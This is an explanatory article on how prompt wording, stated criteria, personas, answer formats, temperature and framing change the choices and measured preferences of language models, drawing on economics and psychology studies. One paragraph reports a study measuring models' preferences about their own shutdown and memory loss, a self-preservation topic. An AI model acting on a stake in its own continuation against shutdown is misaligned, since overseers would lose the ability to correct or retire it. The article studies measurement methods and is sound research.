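# How prompts shape the choices and measured preferences of language models

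## What a choice made under a prompt can show

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, a list of instructions or a long document, it produces a reply. Since a prompt can describe a choice, researchers can run experiments on language models like those that economists and psychologists run on people. They describe two investments, two jobs or two policies and ask the model to pick one. From many such answers, they infer what the model prefers or which values it puts first. "Choice" here means only that the reply picks out one option. Counting replies cannot show whether anything in the model resembles wanting.

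The criterion the experimenter names, the wording of the options, the answers she allows and the task surrounding the question can each change which option a model chooses. To judge what a choice is evidence of, a reader needs to know how the model makes its choices.

### From a prompt to a choice rate

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use a prompt that offers two portfolios, one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the other with 12% and 20%, and asks for A or B only. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

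$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

Here x is the prompt, u is the logit of a token, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities. Suppose the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by 0.85 and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then answers A about 70% of the time at temperature 1, 85% at temperature 0.5, and 60% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the rate approaches 100%. Because the prompt and logits are the same in every case, a choice rate is incomplete without the temperature.

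Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is mathematically identical to the random utility model, which economists have long used for human choices. In that model, each option has a fixed value to the chooser, a random shock is added to that value, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. Economists have to infer people's values from their behaviour, but they can read an open-weight model's logits directly, because anyone can inspect its internal numbers. For closed models such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Buchanan and Foster estimate the same quantities from repeated choices.

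Softmax gives every token some probability, so telling a model to reply only with A or B doesn't guarantee that it will. A model that puts 20% on A, 10% on B and the rest on other words will choose A in two thirds of its valid replies. Reporting this as "67% for A" would hide that most replies chose neither.

Many models also write some text before they choose an option. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, call the first token that determines the choice the "pivot token". The text before it varies between runs of the same prompt, and so does the probability of each option at that token. They define the choice rate as the share of N runs that end in a given option. They also prove that the average of an option's probabilities at the pivot token converges to the same value as its choice rate as N grows, provided the software samples at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary.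 The average converges faster, and in their study of simulated shoppers it took about a twentieth of the computation to reach a sufficiently accurate estimate.

Some providers hide these probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them from repeated calls. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the probabilities where they are available and otherwise takes 10 samples at temperature 1.

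How much can a small number of calls establish? Suppose an experimenter sends the same prompt 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gets 14 votes for option A. The estimated rate is 14/20, or 70%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p and N calls runs between the two values of

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

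with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in 0.7 and 20 gives an interval from 48% to 85%. The data fit a model that favours A by almost six to one, and they also fit a model that has no lean at all. A fair coin would land heads 14 or more times in 20 tosses about 6% of the time. With 140 votes out of 200 the interval shrinks to between 63% and 76%, and an experimenter who wants a margin of five points either way needs about 320 calls.

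This interval reflects only the random variation between calls that use one exact prompt. It doesn't account for how the result might change if the experimenter reordered the options or reworded the question, and making more calls with the same prompt won't capture that change.

Some experimenters avoid noise by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model return its most probable answer nearly every time. Twenty identical answers at this setting don't show how strong a preference is, because a model with a 51% lean towards A and a model with a 99% lean produce the same record. Sun and Zhang give the example of a model choosing between two brands of nappies after a price cut. If the probability of choosing the cheaper brand rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the recorded choice flips, but if it rises from 0.01 to 0.49, the recorded choice stays the same. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming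 toolbox* (2025) also warns that commercial services can still vary their answers at temperature 0.

Sampling settings can change results substantially. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) includes a check on one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The measured effect on the model's choices was 22.2 percentage points with one response per prompt at temperature 0, and 16.3 points with twenty responses per prompt at temperature 1. Because the check changed the temperature and the number of responses together, the six-point gap cannot be attributed to either one alone. Experimenters also cannot always set the temperature. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.7 across 37 models but had to run several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, at their provider's default.

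### Three meanings of "preference"

In the most modest sense, a preference is a disposition to choose, meaning that the model tends to pick A under a given prompt. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". The study tested 20 models and required each one to carry out the tasks it chose, so that a choice had some consequence. The models tended to favour, for example, explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. A disposition can be weak or specific to one prompt, but 14 votes out of 20 would be thin evidence even for a disposition that limited.

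Economists usually use "preference" in a stronger sense, to mean a stable ranking of options that explains many separate choices. Such a ranking has to be transitive, meaning that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the chooser instead prefers C to A, a trading partner can charge a small fee for each swap and collect money indefinitely. When choices fit a ranking, researchers can also fit a utility scale, which assigns each outcome a number.

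The evidence that language models have such rankings is mixed. Buchanan and Foster found that their models ranked investments consistently and almost never chose an option that was worse in every respect. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and so could adding a third option that nobody should want. These changes mostly affected the strength of the preferences and not their order, so they matter for the final choice only when two options are close. The options also differed only in return and risk, which makes this about as easy a test of consistency as possible. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several orderings within one model predict its choices better than a single ranking does. By contrast, Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*,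 asked nine open-weight models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found more stability. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, and the results depended more on the choice of model than on the wording of the prompt. Quick settling is evidence of a steady disposition, but a model could have a steady disposition on every question without a single ranking behind them all.

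The question itself may also create the preference, an idea that comes from the psychology of human choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar, and the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2. The students chose a bet from each pair and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, whereas choosing has no such starting point. The economists David Grether and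 Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later traced 90% of the reversals in a new experiment to a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and only 10% to circular preferences. In his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list", particularly when the options are complex and unfamiliar.

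If a model's preferences are constructed in this way, asking for a choice and asking for a price may give two different rankings, with no reason to treat either as the true one. But unstable answers don't always reflect constructed preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human judgements that developers use to train models, distinguishes constructed preferences from cases where the person has no attitude on the matter and cases where the answers depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of presentation. The same distinction applies to models. A model that always picks the first option will choose A 50% of the time if the experimenter asks equally often in both orders, just like a model with no preference between the options. The experimenter can tell the two apart only by looking at the rate for each order separately.

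An experimenter can tell the three readings apart with different tests. Repeating one prompt measures a disposition. Testing for a ranking requires new pairs drawn from the same options, and checking whether the method of asking helped produce the answer requires a second method.

### Two meanings of "constrained"

Researchers often call a prompt "constrained", which can mean either that it prescribes the criterion for the decision or that it restricts the answers the model can give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of constraint, in separate parts of its study of 24 models. To prescribe the criterion, it puts a ranked list of 16 values in the system prompt, the text that sets a model's role and rules before a conversation starts, and tells the model always to choose the higher-ranked value when two conflict. To test the effect of restricting answers,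 it compares a forced choice between two options with an expanded choice that also permits "equal" or "it depends".

Suppose a company is dividing a bonus. Option A gives two teams 50 dollars each, and option B gives one team 80 dollars and the other 40. After that description, a prompt can end in any of four ways:

| | Restricted answers | Answers in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended instruction** (no criterion) | "Which option do you choose? Reply with A or B only." | "Which option do you choose? Answer in your own words." |
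| **Criterion instruction** | "Choose the option that treats the teams more equally. Reply with A or B only." | "Choose the option that treats the teams more equally. Answer in your own words." |

The same 14 votes for A mean different things in different cells. In the top left, they are weak evidence that the model leans towards the equal split when the prompt gives no criterion. In the bottom left, A is the correct answer under the stated criterion and the other six replies are mistakes, so the result doesn't show a 70% preference for equality.

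The right-hand column has a different problem. A model that answers freely may point out that 60 dollars each would cost the company no more than option B, or ask which team did more of the work, and someone then has to decide how to count that reply. The restricted prompts avoid this problem but lose the information in such replies, and a limit of one token also stops the model from reasoning before it answers. Buchanan and Foster compare choices of this kind to people's fast, intuitive judgements.

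### Why the distinctions matter in practice

Companies already let models make financial decisions. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so an investor who delegates the same decision to two models may get different portfolios. Researchers also use measured values in arguments about safety. Mahajan and colleagues use 3,000 dilemmas that other researchers wrote to find out which values an AI system puts first when the stakes are high, on the view that risk depends on what systems tend to do as well as what they can do.

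Claims about welfare rest on the same kind of measurement. Anthropic publishes welfare assessments of its models, and in November 2025 it committed to question each model before retiring it and to publish the answers. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured eight models' preferences over 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory. The study used five instruments, each a fixed prompt format with a scoring rule, and 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the instrument. The estimate comes from a short research sprint and covers only the five models that gave enough usable answers, which do not include Claude. Even so, it is a reason to ask how a developer asked its questions before relying on the answers.

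An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about a model's preferences from its choices first has to decide whether the instruction will name a criterion for choosing or leave it open. She then checks whether her description of the options favours one of them, and decides which answers to permit. From the model's choices, she can try to work out what rule would produce them and whether they fit on a common scale. The result then has to hold when she changes the context and the method of asking. After that, she can compare it with the model's behaviour in actual tasks and with measurements of its internals, and decide how strong a claim the evidence supports.

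## Telling a model which criterion to decide by

An experimenter can measure how a criterion affects a model's choices by keeping the decisions the same and changing one sentence of the prompt. One version of the prompt gives an open-ended instruction, and each of the others gives a criterion, such as "Choose the option with the highest total payoff." The experimenter sends each version many times and compares how often the model chooses each option.

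As in the company bonus example, only the arms that give the model a criterion have correct answers. The comparison is useful only if the criteria favour different options, so the researcher has to choose decisions where they do.

### Decisions that separate the criteria

Economists often study fairness with the dictator game, in which one player chooses how to divide some money and the other player has to accept the result. Suppose a model chooses in two such games. Each option is a pair of payoffs, with the other player's first and the model's second.

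| Criterion | Game 1: Left (400, 400) or Right (750, 375) | Game 2: Left (200, 700) or Right (600, 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Left (400 against 375) | Left (700 against 600) |
| Fairness, meaning the smallest gap | Left (0 against 375) | Right (0 against 500) |
| Total payoff | Right (1,125 against 800) | Right (1,200 against 900) |

The two games together distinguish all three criteria, but neither does so by itself. In game 1, a selfish chooser and a fair one both pick Left. In game 2, a fair chooser and one who maximises the total both pick Right. None of the three criteria leads to Right in game 1 and Left in game 2, which is the more unequal option both times, so a model that often answers this way may be misreading the payoffs.

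The table can also mislead, because a model that always answers "Left" looks selfish and one that always answers "Right" looks as if it maximises the total, even if the numbers don't influence either model's answers. Asking about each game with the options in both orders avoids this problem.

The word "fairness" causes a subtler problem because it can mean giving the poorer player as much as possible or making the gap as small as possible. Both criteria lead to the same choices here, since the more equal option also gives the poorer player more (400 rather than 375 in game 1, and 600 rather than 200 in game 2). To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a game in which equality hurts both players, such as a choice between (600, 300) and (0, 0). Someone who cares only about the gap would pick (0, 0).

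### Agents with a single concern

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran this kind of experiment with six dictator games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had given to human subjects in 2002. They call a language model that stands in for a person *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. For these games they used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and a DeepSeek model. Newer generations have since replaced these models.

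In the open-ended arm, each model read a description of the game and gave its preferred allocation. In the other arms, the prompt also contained one of three sentences: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff". Each model played each game 100 times under each instruction, at temperature 1.

With a criterion in the prompt, the models nearly always picked the option it favoured. Without one, Llama-3-70B tended to favour its own payoff, and the other three tended to favour the larger total. Each model was consistent, but none resembled the human subjects, whose rate of choosing Left ranged from 27% to 100% across the six games. The original study is almost certainly in the models' training data, but their choices differed from its results, so they were not simply reproducing the study.

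In a few cases, models did not follow the instruction. DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not pick the most equal allocation in a game where that choice was spiteful, like (0, 0) in the example above. No human subject had picked it either. The models' answers may reflect a different sense of "fairness", such as concern for the poorer player, or a tendency to avoid harming the other player may have outweighed the instruction. The result fits both explanations because the prompt doesn't define "fairness". An instruction to "choose the option with the smallest difference between the two payoffs" would rule out the first.

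In another game, both options had the same total payoff, so the total-payoff instruction gave no reason to prefer either. GPT-4o still picked Right every time it got that instruction, so something other than total payoff must have determined its choice, perhaps a second concern or the option's position.

Charness and Rabin had described their human subjects with a formula instead of a sentence. If the other player gets π_A and the chooser gets π_B, the chooser's utility is

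$$U(\pi_A, \pi_B) = (\rho r + \sigma s)\,\pi_A + (1 - \rho r - \sigma s)\,\pi_B$$

Here r is 1 if the chooser gets at least as much as the other player and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if the chooser gets at most as much and 0 otherwise. So ρ is the weight the chooser puts on the other player's money when ahead, and σ is the weight when behind. A chooser with both at 0 is selfish, and one with both at 0.5 maximises the two players' total. In game 1, Right gives the chooser a utility of 375 + 375σ and Left gives 400, so the chooser prefers Right once σ exceeds about 7%. In game 2, Left gives 700 − 500ρ and Right gives 600, so the chooser prefers Right once ρ exceeds 20%.

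Horton and colleagues argue that a written instruction is more flexible than this formula. The formula covers exactly two players and cannot include extra facts, such as that the players are friends. A researcher can reuse the instruction "You only care about efficiency" in a new setting without re-estimating anything, and can check it on simple cases where she knows the right answer.

They also combined the instructed agents to imitate people. For each instruction, they recorded how often the model chose Left in each of the six games, then looked for the mix of agents whose combined rates came closest to the human ones. For GPT-4o, the best mix had 53% own-payoff agents, 37% total-payoff agents and 10% fairness agents. For the other three models, the best mix had no fairness agents. If every agent followed its instruction, GPT-4o's mix would choose Left 63% of the time in game 1 and 53%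 in game 2.

The mixes were tested on a different set of games, in which one player first decides whether to let the other choose at all. The mean squared difference from human choice rates was 0.094 for the mixed agents and 0.182 for agents without a criterion. The mixes work because the models follow the instructions so reliably, which also means they are not evidence of what the models themselves prefer. Horton and colleagues add that the result is too weak to show that people are mixtures of the three types.

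### Criteria that come with a role

A prompt can also imply a criterion by giving the model a persona. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could make choices that matched a described character. This ability was fairly new. They note that in Horton's first draft, instructions about fairness or self-interest changed the choices of only the newer GPT-3 models.

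Phelps and Russell wrote three role prompts for each of four characters: cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish. One selfish role was "a shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit". They deliberately left the games' payoffs out of the prompts, so the model had to work out what the character implied for each decision. The three control prompts were "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank prompt.

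Combining each role with 30 random sets of details produced 450 simulated participants. The details included the labels of the options, their order, the partner's pronoun and whether the text was in capitals. Each participant played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, players earn 5 dollars each if both cooperate and 3 dollars each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 dollars and the cooperator earns nothing.

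| Role | Average share given away in the dictator game | Average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The order is sensible, but several predictions failed. Altruistic roles did not give significantly more than cooperative ones in the dictator game. In the dilemma, the control group behaved much like the cooperative group. In the two older versions of GPT-3.5, altruistic roles cooperated less with uncooperative partners, although Phelps and Russell had expected them to cooperate with any partner. The November 2023 version came closer to the prediction, cooperating at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner.

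The control group's 18% is hard to interpret because every prompt for the dictator game, including the control prompts, contained the sentence "The object is to earn money for yourself." The control group therefore had a criterion, self-interest. The altruistic group had two conflicting instructions, which may be one reason it gave away less than half of the money.

Failed replies are another problem. The design implies 1,620 dictator games per group, but the cooperative group produced 1,615 valid replies and the control group only 1,469. The control group therefore lost about 9% of its data to refusals and invalid answers. Phelps and Russell excluded these cases from their analysis. If the model tended to refuse under particular wordings, the control average describes only the wordings that produced valid replies.

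The less directly a persona bears on the decision, the less predictable its effect becomes. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate a shop's decision to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, on a scale from 1 ("Very Unfair") to 4 ("Completely Fair"). Compared with its ratings under a moderate persona, its ratings averaged 1.4 points lower under a socialist persona and 0.9 points higher under a libertarian one. The personas' ratings kept the same left-to-right order in ten rewordings and in ten more versions that GPT-4 wrote specifically to break it. But in translations into ten other languages, the "liberal" persona's ratings moved from 0.7 points below the moderate's to 0.1 above. Horton and colleagues suggest that the political labels may have different meanings outside English-speaking countries.

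Personas that imply no criterion can still change a model's choices. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models 14 personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation, and compared each with a baseline without a persona. In four economic games, including the dictator game, 35.7% of the 280 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The share was higher for occupations (48.3%) than for the other traits (26.3%).

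The same personas did not significantly change how consistent the choices were in any of 112 comparisons with the baseline. Wang and colleagues measured consistency by having each model divide 100 points in 25 rounds with changing exchange rates, then calculating how close its choices came to fitting a single ranking of outcomes. A persona seems able to change which preferences a model displays without making them less consistent.

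Changing the answer format had a larger effect than changing the persona. When the models had to pick from 21 listed amounts instead of stating any amount, the results differed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons in the games. The two small models also became less consistent in the division task, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not.

These percentages count statistically significant differences and don't measure their size. Even a small shift can be significant when a model's answers vary very little. GPT-4o, for instance, gave exactly 50 dollars in all 100 baseline dictator games.

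Naming one value in a prompt can also affect a model's answers about other values. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, a 57-item psychological questionnaire that measures 19 values. They compared a basic prompt with a "Value Anchor" prompt, which adds "Answer as a person that is" followed by a description of one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

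Psychologists arrange the 19 values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Under the Value Anchor prompt, the models scored the named value highest, its neighbours high, and values on the far side of the circle lowest. This brought the pattern of correlations between values much closer to the human one. On Rozen and colleagues' measure of distance from the human pattern, where 0 is a perfect match, Gemini Pro at temperature 0 fell from 0.87 with the basic prompt to 0.11 with the anchor, and GPT-4 from 0.92 to 0.23.

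The questionnaire measures stated preferences, so the result may not carry over to concrete choices. If it does, telling a model to decide by one criterion can also change how much weight it gives to others. An experimenter who tells a model to value rules and then finds that it also favours tradition can't conclude that the two preferences are independent, because the second may be a side effect of the instruction.

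### "Decide only by this" and "consider this"

The instruction "You only care about your own payoff" tells the model to ignore every other criterion. It gives the question a correct answer, so the experimenter measures compliance. A milder instruction, such as "Consider how much the two players get in total, then choose the option you prefer," draws attention to a criterion but leaves the decision open. Since no answer is correct in that case, the experimenter measures how far the choice rate moves from the open-ended arm.

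Suppose a model picks Right in game 2 in 40% of replies to the open-ended instruction. When told to decide only by total payoff, it picks Right in 97% of replies, so it can apply the criterion. When told to consider total payoff and then choose, it picks Right in 55%. The 15-point increase over the open-ended instruction suggests that mentioning total payoff influences the model's choice but doesn't determine it. If the rate had risen to 95% instead, the experimenter should suspect that the model treats any mention of a criterion as an instruction to decide by it. Experimental economists call this problem a demand effect in human subjects, who often try to guess what the experimenter wants.

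The precedent comes from research on food choice. In an experiment published in 2011, Todd Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Antonio Rangel directed people's attention to the health or the taste of food. *Pleasure or Health?*, a review, describes a brain-imaging study of this kind, in which people who were not dieting made healthier choices when researchers directed their attention to health.

Directing attention doesn't always move choices towards the criterion that the cue names. *Health and Pleasure in Consumers' Dietary Food Choices* describes another brain-imaging study, in which cues about the healthiness of healthy food made people choose it more often, but so did cues about its tastiness. The effects of the two cues did not differ significantly. One possible reason is that both drew attention to the healthy option, and this attention made people choose it more. The review also describes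 an experiment in which people chose smaller portions when thinking about either health or pleasure than when choosing freely. An experimenter who uses a "consider" instruction therefore needs a second one that names a different criterion. If both instructions increase choices of the same option by the same amount, the criterion probably isn't the cause.

It is hard to find a published test that gives a language model both kinds of instruction for the same decisions. The closest example is an experiment by Guo with GPT-3.5, which Phelps and Russell summarise. In one condition, the prompt gave the model three priorities, "profit maximization, strategic thinking, and social preferences", and in the other it left out social preferences. When the prompt included them, the model cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma and accepted more offers in a game where one player proposes a split and the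 other can reject it. Like a "consider" instruction, Guo's prompt adds a consideration without saying how much it should count. But no condition makes social preferences the only criterion, so we can't tell how large the effect of mentioning them is relative to the effect of deciding by them alone.

### More than one criterion

Most real prompts name several criteria, and someone has to decide what happens when they conflict. A common method is to put a ranked list in the system prompt, as Mahajan and colleagues did with 16 values. A ranking of n values settles n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise conflicts, which is 120 for 16 values.

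To follow a ranked list of values, a model has to identify which values are at stake, find them on the list and pick the option that serves the higher one. A single criterion requires only the last step, so a longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Experimenters should therefore report the list's length along with its effect. They should also measure that effect against the open-ended arm. If a model already agrees with the list in 60% of conflicts without seeing it, a rate of 75% with the list is an improvement of only 15 points.

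A ranking also leaves out how much each value matters. Suppose the prompt ranks the chooser's own payoff above the total. In game 1, a model that follows the ranking strictly picks Left to gain 25 for itself, although this costs the other player 350. By Charness and Rabin's formula, a person who puts 10% weight on the other player's money when behind would give up the 25. A model that picks Right despite the ranking may have ignored the list or treated the order as a rough guide to weights. The experimenter can test this by increasing the gain from Left, which should make a model pick Left more often if it is weighing the payoffs but not if it is ignoring the list.

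Results for pairs of values may not hold for longer lists. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) studies how the small model Qwen2.5-7B prioritises one value over another and tests its predictions only on replies that clearly favour one side. It leaves to later work near ties, conflicts among several values, and priorities that change during a conversation. Many everyday requests involve at least one of these.

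### Compliance and preference

When a model is told "You only care about your own payoff" and picks the selfish option, its choice is not evidence that it is selfish. Developers train models to follow instructions, so we would expect a high rate of compliance whatever the model would otherwise choose. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a model's preferences, but not for Horton and colleagues, who want to simulate people. They compare their instructions to the cards that experimental economists give subjects, for example to assign a cost of 15 tokens to each widget a subject makes.

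A model's compliance with a stated criterion still helps the experimenter interpret the open-ended arm, where the prompt gives no criterion. When Horton and colleagues told Llama-3-70B to care only about total payoff, it generally picked the larger total. Its selfish tendency in the open-ended arm therefore can't be explained by an inability to add up the payoffs.

A model's failures to comply can also be informative, particularly when it follows one instruction more reliably than the opposite one. Suppose a model has to choose between an honest reply and a kind one in a set of dilemmas. It picks the honest reply 95% of the time when the prompt puts honesty first, and 30% of the time when the prompt puts kindness first. It therefore fails to follow the honesty instruction 5% of the time and the kindness instruction 30% of the time, which suggests a lean towards honesty.

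The experimenter can estimate that lean by assuming that the two instructions shift the difference between the options' logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. The difference is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in one arm and ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 in the other. The midpoint is 1.05, which corresponds to choosing the honest reply about 74% of the time. She can check this estimate against the open-ended arm. If the rate there is close to 74%, the two methods agree. If it is close to 50%, the unequal failures probably have another cause, such as kindness being harder to recognise in these dilemmas.

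Choices made under an open-ended instruction may also reflect compliance with the prompt. Phelps and Russell argue that no behaviour is intrinsic to a model, because the prompt always calls up some character. Even the "helpful assistant" usually depends on text that the user doesn't see. On this view, an open-ended instruction is no better than any other prompt at revealing what the model prefers. They are right that no prompt is neutral, but some prompts are still more informative than others. A choice that stays the same across many open-ended wordings is better evidence of a preference than one that the model makes only when told to. Horton and colleagues described each game in only one way, so their open-ended results are weaker evidence than the steady difference between Llama-3-70B and the other models might suggest.

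### Control arms

An experimenter who wants to separate compliance from preference needs more than one control. For the games above, a full design could include these arms:

| Arm | Sentence added to the prompt | What the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, in several wordings | None, or "You are a helpful assistant." | Whether the model leans one way without a criterion |
| Criterion | "You only care about the total payoff of both players." | Whether the model can apply the criterion |
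| Opposite criterion | "Choose the option with the lowest total payoff." | Whether compliance depends on the direction |
| Consideration | "Consider the total payoff, then choose the option you prefer." | Whether attention alone changes the choice |
| Irrelevant instruction | "You enjoy gardening." | Whether any extra sentence changes the choice |

The irrelevant instruction serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. In an earlier study that Horton and colleagues cite, Manning and Horton gave agents hobbies and favourite television programmes. These details did little to bring the agents' choices in the dictator games closer to human ones, but giving them concerns such as fairness and self-interest did. Personas with no obvious connection to the task still changed choices in more than a third of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, so an experimenter can't assume that an irrelevant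 instruction has no effect.

Everything except the added sentence should be identical across the arms. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests whether pressure in the prompt changes which of two opposing values a model favours, and keeps the scenario templates, value pairs, option order, model and generation settings the same in every arm. It compares responses to prompts at different levels of pressure with 180 responses to prompts without pressure. The experimenter should also check the shared text for hidden criteria, since a sentence like "The object is to earn money for yourself" gives the model a criterion in every arm.

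Even a carefully matched prompt can change more than the experimenter intends. Horton and colleagues asked 43 models to hire one of two applicants for a dishwashing job, with or without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage raised the hired applicant's pay by about $1.30 an hour, or by about $2 when the prompt also gave $12 as the typical wage. Without a stated typical wage, the models probably filled in one of their own, which may have depended on the wages the applicants asked for. Similarly, in a dictator game that doesn't say who the other player is, a sentence about fairness might make the model treat that player as a friend, and the experimenter would then also be measuring the effect of friendship.

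Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of invalid answers. Phelps and Russell's control group shows why experimenters should report it separately for each arm. If 9% of replies are missing from one arm and almost none from another, the true difference between them could be up to nine percentage points larger or smaller than the measured one.

Because prompts are easy to rewrite, a researcher can try dozens of criterion instructions and report only the one that worked. Horton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, which is rerunning an analysis until it gives a significant result. They recommend publishing the code and repeating the experiment with many variations of the prompt. Phelps and Russell took a modest step in this direction by using three wordings for each character. An experimenter can go further by writing all the wordings before collecting any data and reporting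 the result for each one.

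## Wording that changes choices without naming a criterion

A prompt that names no criterion can still favour an option through its wording. Framing is the way an experimenter words a set of options, for example as lives saved or as deaths. If a model chooses differently under two wordings of the same options, you can't tell what it prefers from either choice alone. This holds only if both wordings describe the same options, and some published pairs of prompts do so only loosely.

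### Lives saved and deaths

The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another as deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Share choosing the sure option |
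|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same. Both gambles give a 1/3 chance that all 600 survive and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die. The expected number of survivors is 200 for every option. Anyone who chooses by outcomes alone and prefers the sure option in the first row must also prefer it in the second.

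Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further life counts for a little less. Suppose x lives have a value of x^0.88, the exponent they later estimated from people's choices between gambles. Saving 200 people is then worth 106, and a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so the sure option looks better. A certain loss of 400 weighs 195, and a 2/3 chance of losing 600 weighs 186, so now the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

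The arithmetic holds only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. A participant who takes it to mean at least 200 has a good reason to prefer the sure option, but only in the first row. Even so, a researcher who had used only the first wording would have reported that people avoid risk when lives are at stake, and one who had used only the second would have reported that they seek it.

In 2023, Gaurav Suri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, rated an item as more effective when the prompt described the item's features positively than when it gave the same information negatively. Human participants did the same. The task was to rate one item, not to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble.

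Newer models may react differently. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, management scenarios in pairs that differed only in a feature that should not matter, such as a gain or loss frame. The models answered on a scale with n points, and Kraishan scored each pair as

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the manipulation, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. The average for framing was −0.336. On an 11-point scale, the wording therefore moved the models by more than three points in the opposite direction to people.

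All seven models were tested on the same five scenarios, so their agreement doesn't show that the reversal would hold in other scenarios. Every model would also appear to reverse if the benchmark gave k the wrong sign for these items. Even if the direction is wrong, the large shift is evidence that the answers depended on the frame.

### A vote on survival

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models from 11 families on an imaginary vote. Everyone chooses option A or option B, and the result becomes public. The model has to answer as if it were a living person, with one letter. Wang and Zhang wrote two versions:

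- **Individual wording:** You survive if you choose A. If you choose B and fewer than 50% of people choose B, you die.
- **Majority wording:** If more than 50% of people choose A, those who chose B die. If more than 50% choose B, everyone survives.

Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the individual wording and 68.8% of replies to the majority wording. An experimenter who used only the individual wording would conclude that language models protect themselves rather than others, while the majority wording would suggest that most of them take a personal risk for the group.

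Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but neither version covers every case:

| Share choosing B | Your choice | Individual wording | Majority wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | A | You survive | You survive |
| Over 50% | B | Not stated | You survive |
| Exactly 50% | A | You survive | Not stated |
| Exactly 50% | B | Not stated | Not stated |
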